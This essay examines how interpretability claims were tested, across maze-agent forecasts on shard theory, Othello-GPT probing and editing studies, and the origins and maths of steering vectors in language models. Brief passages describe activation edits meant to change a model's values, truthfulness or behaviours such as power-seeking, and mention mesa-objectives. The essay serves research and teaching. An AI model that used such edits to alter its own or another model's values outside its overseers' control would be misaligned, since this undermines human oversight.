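A strict judge's ranking would be the exact reverse of a generous judge's. "No" seems the better answer, because success rates of 50% and 14% are far from 75%, and the team also found later that the mouse was hard to redirect to places far from its route. A had anticipated this difficulty and thought 75% of mazes was much too high a threshold. A also noted that nudging the mouse toward a distant tile is probably easier than making it arrive exactly there.

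The reader who asked about the far corners made a more precise forecast, with 75% confidence that the team would find no edit of under 10% of the activations that got the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes at least 33% of the time. The mouse had to get there within the average number of steps it takes to reach cheese in the top-right corner. If we take Turner's guesses at face value and score the corners separately, the forecast was wrong about the top left (−1.39) and right about the bottom right (−0.29). The average is −0.84, a little worse than the −0.69 from answering 50% to everything. Turner's guesses didn't account for the time limit, so even this result is uncertain, but anyone with the network could test the forecast properly.

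### Questions that might have separated people

An appendix to the questionnaire asked about the effects of distance. D gave a 70% probability that the mouse was more likely to get the cheese when the cheese was close to the decision square in a straight line, and 73% that this was true when the cheese was close in steps, holding other factors fixed. The team later found strong evidence for the effect of steps and weak evidence for the straight-line effect. D gave the two effects similar probabilities, so D evidently did not regard them as rival hypotheses, although the contrast between them was central to the team's argument for shard theory.

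D also gave a 40% chance that the number of steps matters only because a longer path gives a randomly moving mouse more chances to go astray. This was a good possibility to ask about in advance because it doesn't involve the mouse's goals. Later experiments with edited mazes were evidence against this explanation, because a longer path changed the mouse's first move.

B and C disagreed about the network's critic. TurnTrout asked how often the mouse's most probable move would lead to the state the critic rated highest. B gave an 85% probability to this happening at three-quarters or more of the decision squares in ordinary test mazes, and C gave it 20%. The likelihood ratio would have been 4.25 in B's favor if this prediction had proved true, and 5.3 in C's favor if it had proved false.

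Agreement between the actor and the critic may not show that the network searches for states it values highly, because the two share most of their layers and could agree without any search. B could therefore consistently think agreement likely while giving only a 0.5% chance that the network has a single objective that it plans over. It would still be useful to know whether the mouse walks away from the place its critic values most, as the CoinRun agent had already done, but the team does not seem to have published an answer.

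### The promised retrospective

Turner promised that the team would later post its own answers in a retrospective, but no such post seems to have appeared. When a reader asked about results, he said that the team did not have answers to all the questions, because he had included some of them to avoid giving away its findings. That was sensible, but it meant that many of the respondents' forecasts could not be scored.

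A few of Turner's own forecasts are public. In the results post, he says he initially gave a 70% chance that subtracting activation vectors would work at least as well as Hilton and colleagues' method of blinding an agent to buzzsaws. He lowered this to 40% on March 4, after realizing that buzzsaws move around the screen while the cheese stays put, and raised it to 60% on March 9 after further results. This is a good record because it shows when he changed his mind and mostly why. But the forecast is about how well a technique works, so someone who rejects shard theory entirely could have given the same numbers. The same is true of his forecasts about language models.

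Turner said that he would not have tried the project without shard theory, and that he felt it had led him to the truth faster. He added that a careful assessment of how much credit the theory deserved would depend on his preregistered predictions, which outsiders would need to see to make that assessment themselves. In 2024 he claimed credit for a forecast about language models that the results post had recorded. He deserved the credit, since the forecast was public before the outcome, but one success picked by the forecaster is weak evidence of his overall record. If someone makes twenty independent forecasts at 60%, about twelve should come true, and any of those twelve would look impressive by itself.

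### Forecasts without stated assumptions

One commenter praised the exercise but asked whether the team had also written down conditional forecasts, of the form "if my assumption holds, I expect this, and if it does not, I expect that". The commenter pointed out that when people know only that a forecast failed, they have a lot of freedom to explain the error away while keeping the assumptions they are most attached to. This is another instance of Duhem's problem, and writing down conditional forecasts is a practical remedy.

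The straight-line effect shows how the remedy would work. The important assumption is that the network can measure the length of a path through the maze. Suppose that before the regression, the two sides had agreed on these probabilities that cheese would attract the mouse more when it looked close on the screen. The numbers are invented:

| Theory | Network measures paths well | Network measures paths badly |
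|---|---|---|
| Several shards | 80% | 80% |
| One discounted objective | 10% | 70% |

If the effect appears in a network that measures paths well, it favors shard theory by 8 to 1. In a network that measures them badly, the ratio is only 80 to 70, which is almost no evidence. If both kinds of network are equally likely, the objective theory implies a 40% chance of the effect overall, and the ratio is 2 to 1. So the most valuable next step would have been to find out how well the network measures paths. With the table written down, everyone would have noticed if either side changed its view of the network's abilities after seeing the result.

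A's answer suggests that the bottom-right figure should be high. A expected straight-line distance to matter and distance through the maze not to, and connected this to the network being convolutional, an architecture A thought badly suited to mazes. A did not use shard theory in the explanation. The forecast deserves little credit, because A had talked to the team beforehand and was wrong about distance through the maze. But A's reasoning shows that a person could reach shard theory's supposedly distinctive prediction by thinking only about architecture.

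### The proposed bet on DreamerV3

A reader of the team's April 2023 analysis who favored the consequentialist view challenged the team most directly. This reader suspected that a weak training method had caused the mouse's odd preferences, and that stronger agents would look more like pure maximizers of reward. Turner disagreed that the network was weak, since it had mastered the mazes it trained on.

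The reader proposed training a different kind of agent, DreamerV3, on the same mazes. DreamerV3 is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains three networks: a model of the environment, a critic, and an actor that picks moves. The model carries memory from one step to the next, and the actor chooses moves using the model's internal state. According to the reader, a trained DreamerV3 agent does no explicit tree search when it acts. This mattered to Turner, who had said that an agent that planned with its model during play would be a substantially different case.

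The original mouse got the cheese in about 69% of test mazes. The reader offered to bet at even odds that a medium or extra-large DreamerV3 agent would get it more than 90% of the time, and gave a 20% chance that it would do so more than 99% of the time. Turner expected the agent to learn faster in training but still miss some cheese in testing. He said he would be "somewhat surprised" by more than 90% and "very surprised" by more than 99%. He offered to study the algorithm and name his own odds if the two disagreed enough.

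Turner's phrases need numbers before anyone can say how informative the bet would be. Suppose that "somewhat surprised" means 20% and "very surprised" means 5%. The forecasts for the three possible ranges are then:

| Share of test mazes in which the agent gets the cheese | Reader | Turner, on these assumptions | Likelihood ratio for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or less | 50% | 80% | 0.63 |
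| Over 90%, up to 99% | 30% | 15% | 2 |
| Over 99% | 20% | 5% | 4 |

These forecasts differed enough to allow a bet. If a ticket paid a dollar when the agent got the cheese in more than 90% of mazes, the reader would value it at 50 cents and Turner would value it at 20 cents. If Turner sold it to the reader for 35 cents, each would expect to gain 15 cents.

Turner does not seem to have named any odds, and nobody seems to have published the experiment. The reader had noted that the code for DreamerV3 and the mazes was available, and had offered a small bounty for running the experiment.

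Before betting, the two would have had to agree on which mazes to count, how long an episode lasts, and how many agents to train. Many mazes have no decision square because the cheese lies on the way to the corner, and including them would raise any agent's score. An agent that wanders is more likely to find the cheese in a longer episode, and a single training run could be unusual.

Even a perfectly specified bet would have been a better test of the reader's view of strong algorithms than of the consequentialist description. A flawless planner whose only objective was reaching the top-right corner would often miss the cheese, so a low score would not refute the idea that the agent has a single objective. Nor would a high score refute shard theory, since training might produce a cheese shard that is active everywhere in the maze. Turner thought some changes to training could produce something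 close to this, which he called a "global cheese-shard", though he doubted that many slight changes would.

The reader's prediction still has some bearing on how much the maze results matter, because if a modest change of algorithm removes the mouse's mixed preferences, the team's statistics describe a peculiarity of one kind of agent. Turner replied that neither outcome would much strengthen or weaken shard theory for language models, because the most capable systems of the time did not use such elaborate reinforcement learning. That may be true, but it also means he had decided before the experiment that losing the bet would do little to weaken his theory for language models, where he cared about it most.

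### An adversarial collaboration on consciousness

Neuroscientists have tried to settle this kind of dispute more formally, through adversarial collaborations. In this method, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted, people with opposing theories design a study together and agree in advance on what each theory predicts. One of the most ambitious examples is the Cogitate Consortium's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature* in 2025.

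Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a kind of integrated causal structure, which its supporters expect to find mainly toward the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front, playing a central role. Supporters of both theories and researchers committed to neither jointly preregistered the study design, the predictions on which the theories diverged, and how they would interpret the possible results.

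The 256 participants looked at clearly visible images, such as faces and objects, for different lengths of time while the researchers recorded their brain activity with three methods. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronized for as long as the image was visible. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity involving the prefrontal cortex when the image appeared and another when it disappeared, as the brain updated what it was conscious of.

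Both theories got some predictions right and others wrong. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image, as integrated information theory predicted, but the researchers did not find the sustained synchronization there that the theory required. They could read some information about the image from frontal areas, as workspace theory predicted, but not everything that people were conscious of. They also mostly did not find the second burst of activity that workspace theory predicted when the image disappeared.

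Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory stressed the results from the back of the brain and pointed out that few electrodes had covered the areas where synchronization should have appeared. Supporters of workspace theory stressed the frontal results and questioned whether participants had paid enough attention to the images disappearing for a second burst to follow. Duhem would have led us to expect these replies, but they might also be correct. A new study could check them by using more electrodes or a task that makes people attend to the disappearance.

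People still defended their theories after preregistered predictions failed, but they had agreed to those predictions on the record, so anyone can see which assumptions they changed afterwards. The maze questionnaire had public forecasts but no comparable agreement. A supporter of shard theory chose the questions, and his team did the experiments and judged the results. None of the five people who answered the question about goals had made a prediction for a rival theory that would count against the theory if it failed.

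A joint test on the maze agent would be far cheaper than scanning 256 people. The two sides could start by testing whether the mouse ever turns back after choosing the path to the cheese, which has not been tested. They would have to agree beforehand on how large a change in its move probabilities counts as turning back, and on how to rule out misjudged distances. Someone from neither side could then run the published network on a few thousand mazes.

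## Reading the board inside Othello-playing transformers

Unlike the maze questionnaire, the work on Othello networks included a clear forecast made on behalf of a rival theory. Before either knew the answer, Chris Olah, who helped found mechanistic interpretability, and Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard computer scientist, disagreed about how one of these networks stored the board.

### A network trained on lists of moves

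In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own color. The trapped discs then change color. One move can change discs on the far side of the board, and a disc can change color many times in a game, which makes it harder to work out the board from a list of moves.

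In *Emergent world representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer with 512 activations per position to continue such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four center squares are filled from the start). The training set contained 20 million games of random legal moves, so the network learned to predict which moves were legal, not which were good. It received no explicit information that a board existed or that B4 is next to C4.

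On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check that it had not just memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another network without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That network's error rate on unseen sequences was 0.02%. This rules out memorizing whole games, but the network could still have learned many small regularities that hold whatever the opening.

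They also trained a network on about 112,000 championship games, which show strategy but are much scarcer. Its top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time.

### What the probes found

Li and colleagues then trained probes on each layer's activations to classify every square as black, white or empty. The nonlinear probes had one hidden layer, which computes several weighted sums and sets the negative ones to zero before a final set of weighted sums. These are the lowest error rates across the layers:

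| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. A square is empty exactly when its name has not appeared in the list of moves, which is easy to detect with a weighted sum. Squares were empty 52.95% of the time, so a probe that always identified the empty squares and guessed the color of the others at random would be wrong on half of the remaining 47.05%, or about 23.5% of all squares. The linear probes' error rates are close to that, so they had probably learned which squares were occupied but very little about who occupied them.

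An accurate nonlinear probe is weaker evidence that the network represents the board than it seems, because the probe may be working out part of the board itself. A large enough probe could extract the list of moves from the activations and compute the whole board from them. The untrained network is a useful control because its activations also carry information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe got a quarter of the squares wrong on it.

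Li and colleagues' edits are better evidence that the network uses the board. They picked a square and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe reported a different color there. They repeated this after every layer from the fourth onward, because later layers bring in information about the real game from earlier positions. They then compared the *N* legal moves on the altered board with the network's top *N* predictions and counted the wrong inclusions and omissions.

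On 1,000 boards that could occur in a real game, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No game in the network's training data led to these boards, so the network must have been computing legal moves from something like the board itself.

### Why the linear failure mattered

These results seemed to conflict with the linear representation hypothesis. Color seemed to be in the activations, and the network seemed to use it, but it did not appear to be stored as a direction. This worried Neel Nanda, as he wrote in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (March 2023). Transformers consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which compute weighted sums, so later layers can easily use a property stored as a direction. Nanda thought a nonlinear representation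 would overturn many of his beliefs about how to reverse-engineer a network.

Another possibility was that the network stored simpler properties as directions and the nonlinear probe combined them into colors. Nanda leaned toward this explanation from the start but considered the success of the edits moderate evidence against it.

Nanda reports that Olah and Wattenberg were independently having the same argument. Olah preregistered the prediction that the probe was computing something from an underlying linear representation. Wattenberg, one of Li's coauthors, thought the representation was genuinely nonlinear.

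### Mine and theirs

Nanda found the answer by studying a single neuron. He changed the last move of a game so that a particular square was no longer a legal next move. He then copied activations, one neuron at a time, from the original run into the altered one. Copying one neuron's activation restored about 75% of the network's original preference for that square.

Nanda looked up the positions in which this neuron was most active. In some of them, a certain square was white and its diagonal neighbor was black, while in others the colors were reversed. In all of them, the opponent held the first square and the player about to move held the second. He wrote in his notes, "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based", and trained a probe to test this.

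The reason this matters is easy to see with numbers. Let *m* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. If *c* is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then *c* is the product of the other two:

| Owner (*m*) | Turn (*t*) | Color (*c* = *m* × *t*) |
|---|---|---|
| Mine (+1) | Black (+1) | Black (+1) |
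| Mine (+1) | White (−1) | White (−1) |
| Theirs (−1) | Black (+1) | White (−1) |
| Theirs (−1) | White (−1) | Black (+1) |

Suppose that a linear probe could read the color from these two numbers. It would need weights *a* and *b* and a constant *k* for which *am* + *bt* + *k* is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black rows require

*a* + *b* + *k* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *k* > 0

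and adding these gives 2*k* > 0. The two white rows require

*a* − *b* + *k* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *k* < 0

which add up to 2*k* < 0. No constant can be both positive and negative, so no weighted sum gets all four rows right. If the four cases are equally common, a probe trained in the usual way does best by giving both numbers a weight of zero, which amounts to guessing the color.

A hidden layer solves the problem immediately, because

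*c* = max(0, *m* + *t*) + max(0, −*m* − *t*) − 1

Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe could do this kind of calculation. Nanda speculated that the probe had learned to find who owned each piece and whose turn it was, and to combine the two.

If it is always black's turn, *t* is always +1 and color is the same as ownership. Nanda therefore trained one linear probe on positions with black to move and another on positions with white to move. Both were nearly perfect. Each also worked fairly well on the other player's turns if he flipped its output, and the two probes had learned almost exactly opposite directions.

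Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, repeated the analysis more carefully. In the best layer, a linear probe for black, white and empty classified 75.0% of squares correctly, and a nonlinear one 98.7%. A linear probe for mine, theirs and empty reached 99.6%. To change who owned a disc, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "theirs" direction to the activations in each layer, which is a form of steering. This simpler edit left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for gradient descent and 2.72 for no edit.

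### A prediction or a rescue?

A critic could say that the linear representation hypothesis failed its test and that its supporters then changed the question. They looked for a color direction, didn't find one, and redefined the variable until a linear probe worked. This is always possible with enough freedom to redefine variables. If a complicated probe can read some property from a network, we can call the probe's output the "real" variable and say that the network represents it linearly, one step later.

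Nanda and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, but Newton's law uses the square of the distance, so we could equally call it a linear representation of the natural variable. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". Wattenberg, who had expected the board representation to be nonlinear, contributed the example.

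There were good reasons to switch to ownership. The network predicts moves for both players, and the rules are the same for both, so describing the board as "mine" and "theirs" lets one set of rules cover every turn. Nanda also got the idea from a neuron before he trained the new probe, so the probe was a test the idea could have failed.

By Lakatos's standard, the repair was progressive, because the new variable also led to discoveries unrelated to the repair itself. One vector addition replaced a long optimization, and some attention heads turned out to attend only to the current player's past moves or only to the opponent's.

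Olah's forecast deserves more credit than Nanda's reinterpretation, because he made it before anyone knew about ownership. It was a discriminating prediction, but an uneven one. The claim that some linear representation exists is easy to confirm once someone finds it and hard to refute, since the right variable might be one that nobody has tried. Suppose there is a 50% chance that researchers find a simple linear variable if one exists, and a 5% chance that they find something equally convincing if none does. Finding it then favors Olah by 10 to 1, while a failed search favors Wattenberg by only 95 to 50, or about 2 to 1. (The numbers are invented.)

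Nanda called the result moderate evidence that networks represent properties linearly, and stressed that it could have gone either way. He also warned against extrapolating from a small network trained on a tidy task to language models. The episode changed Wattenberg's account, and he coauthored the 2023 paper, which presents its findings as adding to the earlier ones rather than contradicting them. That is fair, since the edits had already shown that the network used the board, and only the description of how it stored the board had to change.

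### Encoding the board without using it

By this point, "world model" meant that researchers could read the board from the activations and change the network's moves by editing that board representation. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, showed that the first can be possible without the second. They trained networks of different sizes on random games and found that even one with a single layer and a single attention head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read the board from a one-layer network about as well as from the first layer of a deeper one. But editing the board representation in one-layer networks did not change the predicted moves to match.

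This result is a good warning about probes, though the architecture may make it less surprising. After the network's only layer, all that remains is an output step that computes weighted sums. Whether a move is legal depends on combinations of squares, so a network would be able to do very little with a board it had only just computed. A network with four layers and one head did use its board, much as the eight-layer network did.

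In the eight-layer network, Hazineh and colleagues found that edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect, although probe accuracy was near its peak there. They suggest that the network finishes computing the board state about halfway through its layers and has already used it by the last layers.

They also suspect that it relies on "surface statistics" late in the game, when few squares remain. Nanda and colleagues had similar evidence. From about move 30, the network often got the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it got the board right, increasingly so as the game went on. Late in the game, a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves, so the network may be able to use a shortcut such as checking whether an empty square has the right neighbors.

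But the network still uses the board late in the game. When Nanda and colleagues edited boards after move 30, errors still fell from 1.99 to 0.11. Hazineh and colleagues may have seen a weaker late-game effect partly because they edited one layer at a time, so the network could recover information from the others. Most likely, the network has several overlapping ways to find legal moves.

### How far the board can be edited

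Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, tested a more demanding definition of a board model, under which we might expect to be able to set any square to any state without disturbing the rest. Baldwin trained a network of the same design on 5 million random games and could often edit its representation of the board almost perfectly by adding a vector in a single layer. The edits worked even when they put a disc on a square that nobody had played, which never happens in training.

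Some edits, though, also affected other squares. Changing the disc in one corner from white to black also changed its diagonal neighbor, and the network then gave a legal move a low probability. This prediction was wrong for the intended board but correct for the board the probe now showed. The directions for the two squares overlap, but it is unclear whether the overlap comes from the network or the probe. In games, the state of one square is weak evidence about its neighbor's state, and a probe trained for accuracy will use that evidence.

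To get around this, Baldwin replaced the entire board at once. The probe turns 512 activations into readings for all 64 squares, and its approximate inverse turns desired readings back into 512 activations. Baldwin computed the activations for a board from a different game and used them to overwrite all those at the current position after one of the layers. The network then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the new board, even though overwriting destroys any information the probe does not read. In about 28,000 tests, the method worked best in the fourth and fifth layers, although the probes were most accurate in the sixth.

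Baldwin's other experiments partly support the "mine and theirs" explanation. A linear probe could tell whose turn it was more than 99% of the time. When Baldwin reversed the turn in an early layer, the network rebuilt the board with many discs assigned to the other player, as expected if it uses the turn to work out ownership. But the reversal was incomplete, and in one example the network gave two illegal moves the same probability as the legal ones.

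Finally, Baldwin trained a network on games in which the players favored one corner, and tried to edit that preference. A probe identified the favored corner with 99% accuracy. But similar probes reached 93% on the original network, which had never trained on such games, because discs pile up in the favored corner and the preference can be inferred from their positions. Edits could change the network's top choice to a move toward the new corner, but they never fully removed the old preference, and they disturbed the representation of the board. High probe accuracy therefore does not show that a property has its own direction, which is a problem for anyone who wants to change one property of a network without affecting others.

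### A thousand local rules

None of these studies explained how the network works out the board. An eight-layer transformer cannot start with the opening position and update it after each of 60 moves, as a programmer would, because it processes all the moves in parallel. By the time it has computed the board after one move, the calculation for the next move has reached the same layer and can no longer start from that board.

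*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) examined how the network works out the state of the board. One neuron in an early layer implements the rule that if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to that player. The network does not apply the same rule elsewhere on the board. When one of the discs actually belongs to the other player, the rule is wrong and later layers have to correct the mistake. Across many games, the probes' readings for a square often rose and fell several times from layer to layer, as one would expect if the network were combining many unreliable rules.

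Other neurons seem to compute legal moves from the board. A move is legal if a line of opposing discs leads from that square to one of the player's own discs, and the study counts 1,036 such patterns. For 75.2% of them, it found a neuron in the middle layers that detected the pattern with an F1 score above 0.99. (F1 combines how often a detector is right when it is active with how many of the real cases it catches, and 1 is perfect.) With a threshold of 0.9, the share rose to 90.6%.

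That figure probably understates the network's coverage of patterns that can occur. Each pattern starts at an empty square, runs in one of eight directions over one to six opposing discs, and ends on one of the player's own discs. There are exactly 1,036 such patterns across all 64 squares, but 76 of them start at the four center squares, which are never empty. If the study included those 76, only 960 patterns can occur, and the network has a good detector for about 98% of them.

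Switching off a pattern neuron in the relevant layers lowered the probability of its move by 1.5 percentage points on average. If a position has ten legal moves, each should get about 10%, so the effect is real but modest. Li and colleagues trained the network with dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training and encourages redundancy. This may be why switching off one neuron has so little effect.

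According to the study, the network most likely uses independent rules of thumb, possibly alongside a more compact algorithm. This concerns a different sense of "world model", which is about how the network computes the board. A network could have a correct, editable representation of every square without containing anything like the general rule for flipping discs.

One reply to the study was that rules of thumb may be close to the best this architecture can do. The network must check every square for legal moves in a single pass, so even a general rule would need a separate copy for each place on the board. On this view, the local rules reflect how transformers work and do not show that the network failed to understand Othello. Another suggestion was to train for much longer and look for grokking, in which a network that relies on memorized cases suddenly switches to a general solution.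 A smaller network might also help, since this one's 25 million parameters leave plenty of room for special cases.

### Testing states instead of activations

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) define world-model recovery purely by a network's behavior, without looking at its activations. They treat the world as a set of states and rules for moving between them, and say that a network has recovered that world if the sequences it can generate are exactly the ones the rules allow. Under this definition, it makes no difference whether the network uses one algorithm or many rules of thumb.

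They argue that checking the next move, as Li and colleagues did, is a poor test of this. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all are full, a program that picks columns at random names a legal move for more than 99% of possible boards. It would score almost perfectly on the test even though it keeps no record of the board.

To catch it, a test has to look further ahead. If a column holds 996 discs on one board and 997 on another, the next three discs can go into that column on both boards, but a fourth is legal only on the first. Vafa and colleagues therefore look for the shortest continuations that are legal from one state but not from another, and test whether a network can tell the two states apart. They also test whether the network allows the same continuations after two lists of moves that lead to the same state. This often happens in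 Othello when players make the same moves in a different order.

Their main example is a transformer trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. It gave legal turns almost 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route, but the map implied by its answers contained impossible streets, and its directions became unreliable when the researchers forced it to take detours. In Othello, a network trained on random games did well on the tests, but one trained on championship games did much worse and had trouble when detours replaced the moves it would otherwise have made.

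The network trained on random games comes close to having a world model in the behavioral sense, although it seems to work by heuristics. These findings are compatible because enough local heuristics can together produce correct behavior. Anyone who concludes from the heuristics that the network has no world model must also assume that a world model has to be compact.

In 2025, Vafa and other colleagues tried another definition, based on what a network carries over to a new task. They trained Othello networks further to predict the board. The predicted boards sometimes had errors but still had exactly the same legal moves as the real ones, which suggests that the networks had kept track of legal moves more faithfully than of the board. This fits the earlier results fairly well, because training only on legal moves does not reward a network for tracking discs that don't affect them.

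In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2, to see whether different networks arrive at the same representation. They report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", which relates the models' representations to the board without labeled examples, and found that the models' board features were very similar. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies provided. The similarity does make it unlikely that the board representation is a quirk of one network. But all seven models are transformers trained on the same kind of data, and they could have converged on the same rules of thumb, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them has a compact model of the game.

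A weakness of most of these studies is that the researchers decided in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders partly avoid this problem, and *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) used them to find a feature for tile stability, which nobody had examined before.

### Three ways to read the same network

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who is skeptical of many claims about understanding in language models, discussed the Othello work in a 2025 essay on world models. She took the bag of heuristics as a reason to doubt that the network has a world model in the usual sense, a compact, abstract model that people can use to reason about new situations. In her view, people may need such models because their memory is limited, whereas a large network can store an enormous number of special cases.

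She does not dispute any of the measurements. Her objection applies less to Vafa and colleagues' definition than to Li's, because the tests with states do reward a network for coping with unfamiliar sequences. Evidence about whether a network can use what it has learned when the game changes, for example on a larger board, would matter most to her. The Othello network cannot attempt a larger board because it has no tokens for the additional squares.

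Interpretability researchers mostly cared about other things. For Nanda, the main value of the Othello network was that it tested a basic assumption of his field. He thought Li and colleagues had already shown that a network trained only to predict the next move *can* form a world model, which left little more to say about whether this is possible. Whether language models do so in practice was a separate question. He estimated that the board takes up 128 of the network's 512 dimensions, two for each square. Using that much space is worthwhile here because the network only has to predict legal moves, while a language model has many other uses for the space.

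Some readers of Nanda's analysis were more interested in how predictors compare with agents trained by reward. Nanda had written that the only thing the network "cares about" is playing legal moves. One reader objected that training a network to predict legal moves does not show what its internal goal is, and Nanda agreed that it would be better to describe the training algorithm this way. Hubinger and colleagues draw the same distinction between the training objective and a mesa-objective, although nobody in the discussion claimed that the Othello network had a mesa-objective.

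Another reader argued that an agent trained to win would eventually lose most of its world model. Suppose the first turn of Othello offered a button that won the game. An optimal agent would press it and never learn anything about discs. Chess endgame databases are a real example, since they choose the best move in every position they cover but contain no concepts of chess. The reader thought this was already happening in Othello, because the network trained on championship games played better but had a worse representation of the board.

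Turner replied that what an agent would learn with unlimited training is weak evidence about the agents people build. One optimal policy can be implemented in many ways, some with a world model and some without, so the important question is which of them training tends to produce. The reader agreed that most practical agents would keep some of their world model, but expected specialized ones to lose much of it.

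The championship network is poor evidence for either side. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move, like the other network, rather than training it by reward. It saw only about 112,000 expert games, while the other network saw about 178 times as many random games. The smaller training set alone could explain its illegal moves and less accurate board. Expert games are also less varied, so many kinds of position rarely come up.

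A fair test would start with a network trained on 112,000 random games, which would show how much of the difference comes from the amount of data. Researchers could then take the original network, train one copy with rewards for winning and another for equally long on more random games, and run the same probes and edits on both. If the reader is right, the copy trained to win should gradually stop encoding the discs that don't affect its best move, even as its play improves.

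## Steering vectors in language models

Nanda changed an Othello network's representation of who owned a disc by adding a direction to its activations. Also in 2023, several groups found that they could change language models' output in much the same way. Adding a direction, called a steering vector, could make the output angrier, more truthful or more likely to mention weddings, and it took far less computation than retraining. Turner's group hoped that such vectors would select among a model's motivations. Interpretability researchers saw them as evidence about whether networks store concepts as directions, and many other people wanted a way to control a model with little computation.

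### Where the technique came from

Vector arithmetic in neural networks predates steering vectors. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues trained a network that represents each word as a vector, and found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". In 2016, Tom White computed a "smile vector" for an image generator by subtracting the average for unsmiling faces from the average for smiling ones. Nishant Subramani and colleagues introduced the term "steering vector" in 2022. Working with a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, they kept its parameters fixed and used gradient descent to find a vector that made it write a sentence they had chosen.

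Turner's work on language models grew out of his work on mazes. Earlier work on a "truth vector" had given him the idea for the cheese vector. In January 2023, after seeing the cheese vector work in only a few mazes, he proposed the algebraic value-editing conjecture. The conjecture is that people can deeply change many of a model's alignment-relevant properties without retraining it. The method could be as simple as taking the difference between the model's activations on prompts that elicit nice text and prompts that elicit not-nice text, then adding that difference to its activations on later prompts.

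Turner gave a 60% probability to a more modest claim, that such edits could quickly remove or modify a language model's values. On March 4 he lowered this to 35% because several other vectors had failed in the maze. A teammate also argued that if the conjecture were true, the maze agent should have more than one working vector. In *Maze-solving agents*, Turner recalls agreeing that he would be much more pessimistic if he couldn't find another within a day. He thought for five minutes, and his first idea was the top-right vector. He gave it a 30% chance of working, and it did. On March 9 he raised his probability for language models to 65%, citing further results and related work by others.

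Kenneth Li, who had led the first Othello study, reached the technique through probes. In June 2023 he, Wattenberg and others published inference-time intervention. They trained a probe on each attention head of a language model to tell true answers from false ones, picked the heads with the most accurate probes, and shifted the output *x* of each chosen head to

*x* + *ασθ*

Here *θ* is the direction from false answers to true ones, *σ* is the standard deviation of the activations along it, and *α* sets the strength. The intervention raised the score of Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

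Zou and colleagues followed that October with representation engineering, the most general of the three programs, which covered concepts from honesty to power-seeking.

### Computing the vector

Let *h*(*p*) be the activations at some layer when the model processes the prompt *p*. Turner's group used a single pair of prompts, one with the desired property and one without:

*v* = *h*(*p*⁺) − *h*(*p*⁻)

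When the model processes other text, the researchers add *cv* to its activations *h* at that layer, with the coefficient *c* setting the strength.

Nina Rimsky and colleagues averaged over many pairs instead. They gave the model multiple-choice questions, each followed once by the answer that shows some behavior and once by the answer that doesn't, and recorded the activations *h*ᵢ⁺ and *h*ᵢ⁻ at the answer. With *N* questions, the vector is the mean difference:

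*v* = (1/*N*) Σ (*h*ᵢ⁺ − *h*ᵢ⁻)

Zou and colleagues often used a principal component. If *d*ᵢ is the difference for pair *i*, this is the vector *v* of length 1 that maximizes

Σ (*v*·*d*ᵢ)²

It is the line along which the differences are largest. Squaring removes their signs, so the researchers have to work out separately which end of the line corresponds to "honest".

These methods can give very different answers. Imagine a layer with two activations, of which the first tracks how nice a text is and the second tracks how long it is. In one pair, the nice text gives (3, 5) and the other text (2, 2), so the difference is (1, 3). In a second pair, the nice text gives (4, 1) and the other (3, 4), so the difference is (1, −3). The nice text happened to be longer in the first pair and shorter in the second. If the model's activations on some new text are (2, 2), adding each vector once gives:

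| Method | Vector | New activations |
|---|---|---|
| First pair only | (1, 3) | (3, 5) |
| Second pair only | (1, −3) | (3, −1) |
| Mean difference | (1, 0) | (3, 2) |
| Principal component | (0, 1) | (2, 3) |

The mean keeps the niceness and cancels the length, while the principal component captures length instead because length varies more than niceness. Real data is rarely this extreme, but a vector from one pair will nearly always contain something the researcher didn't intend.

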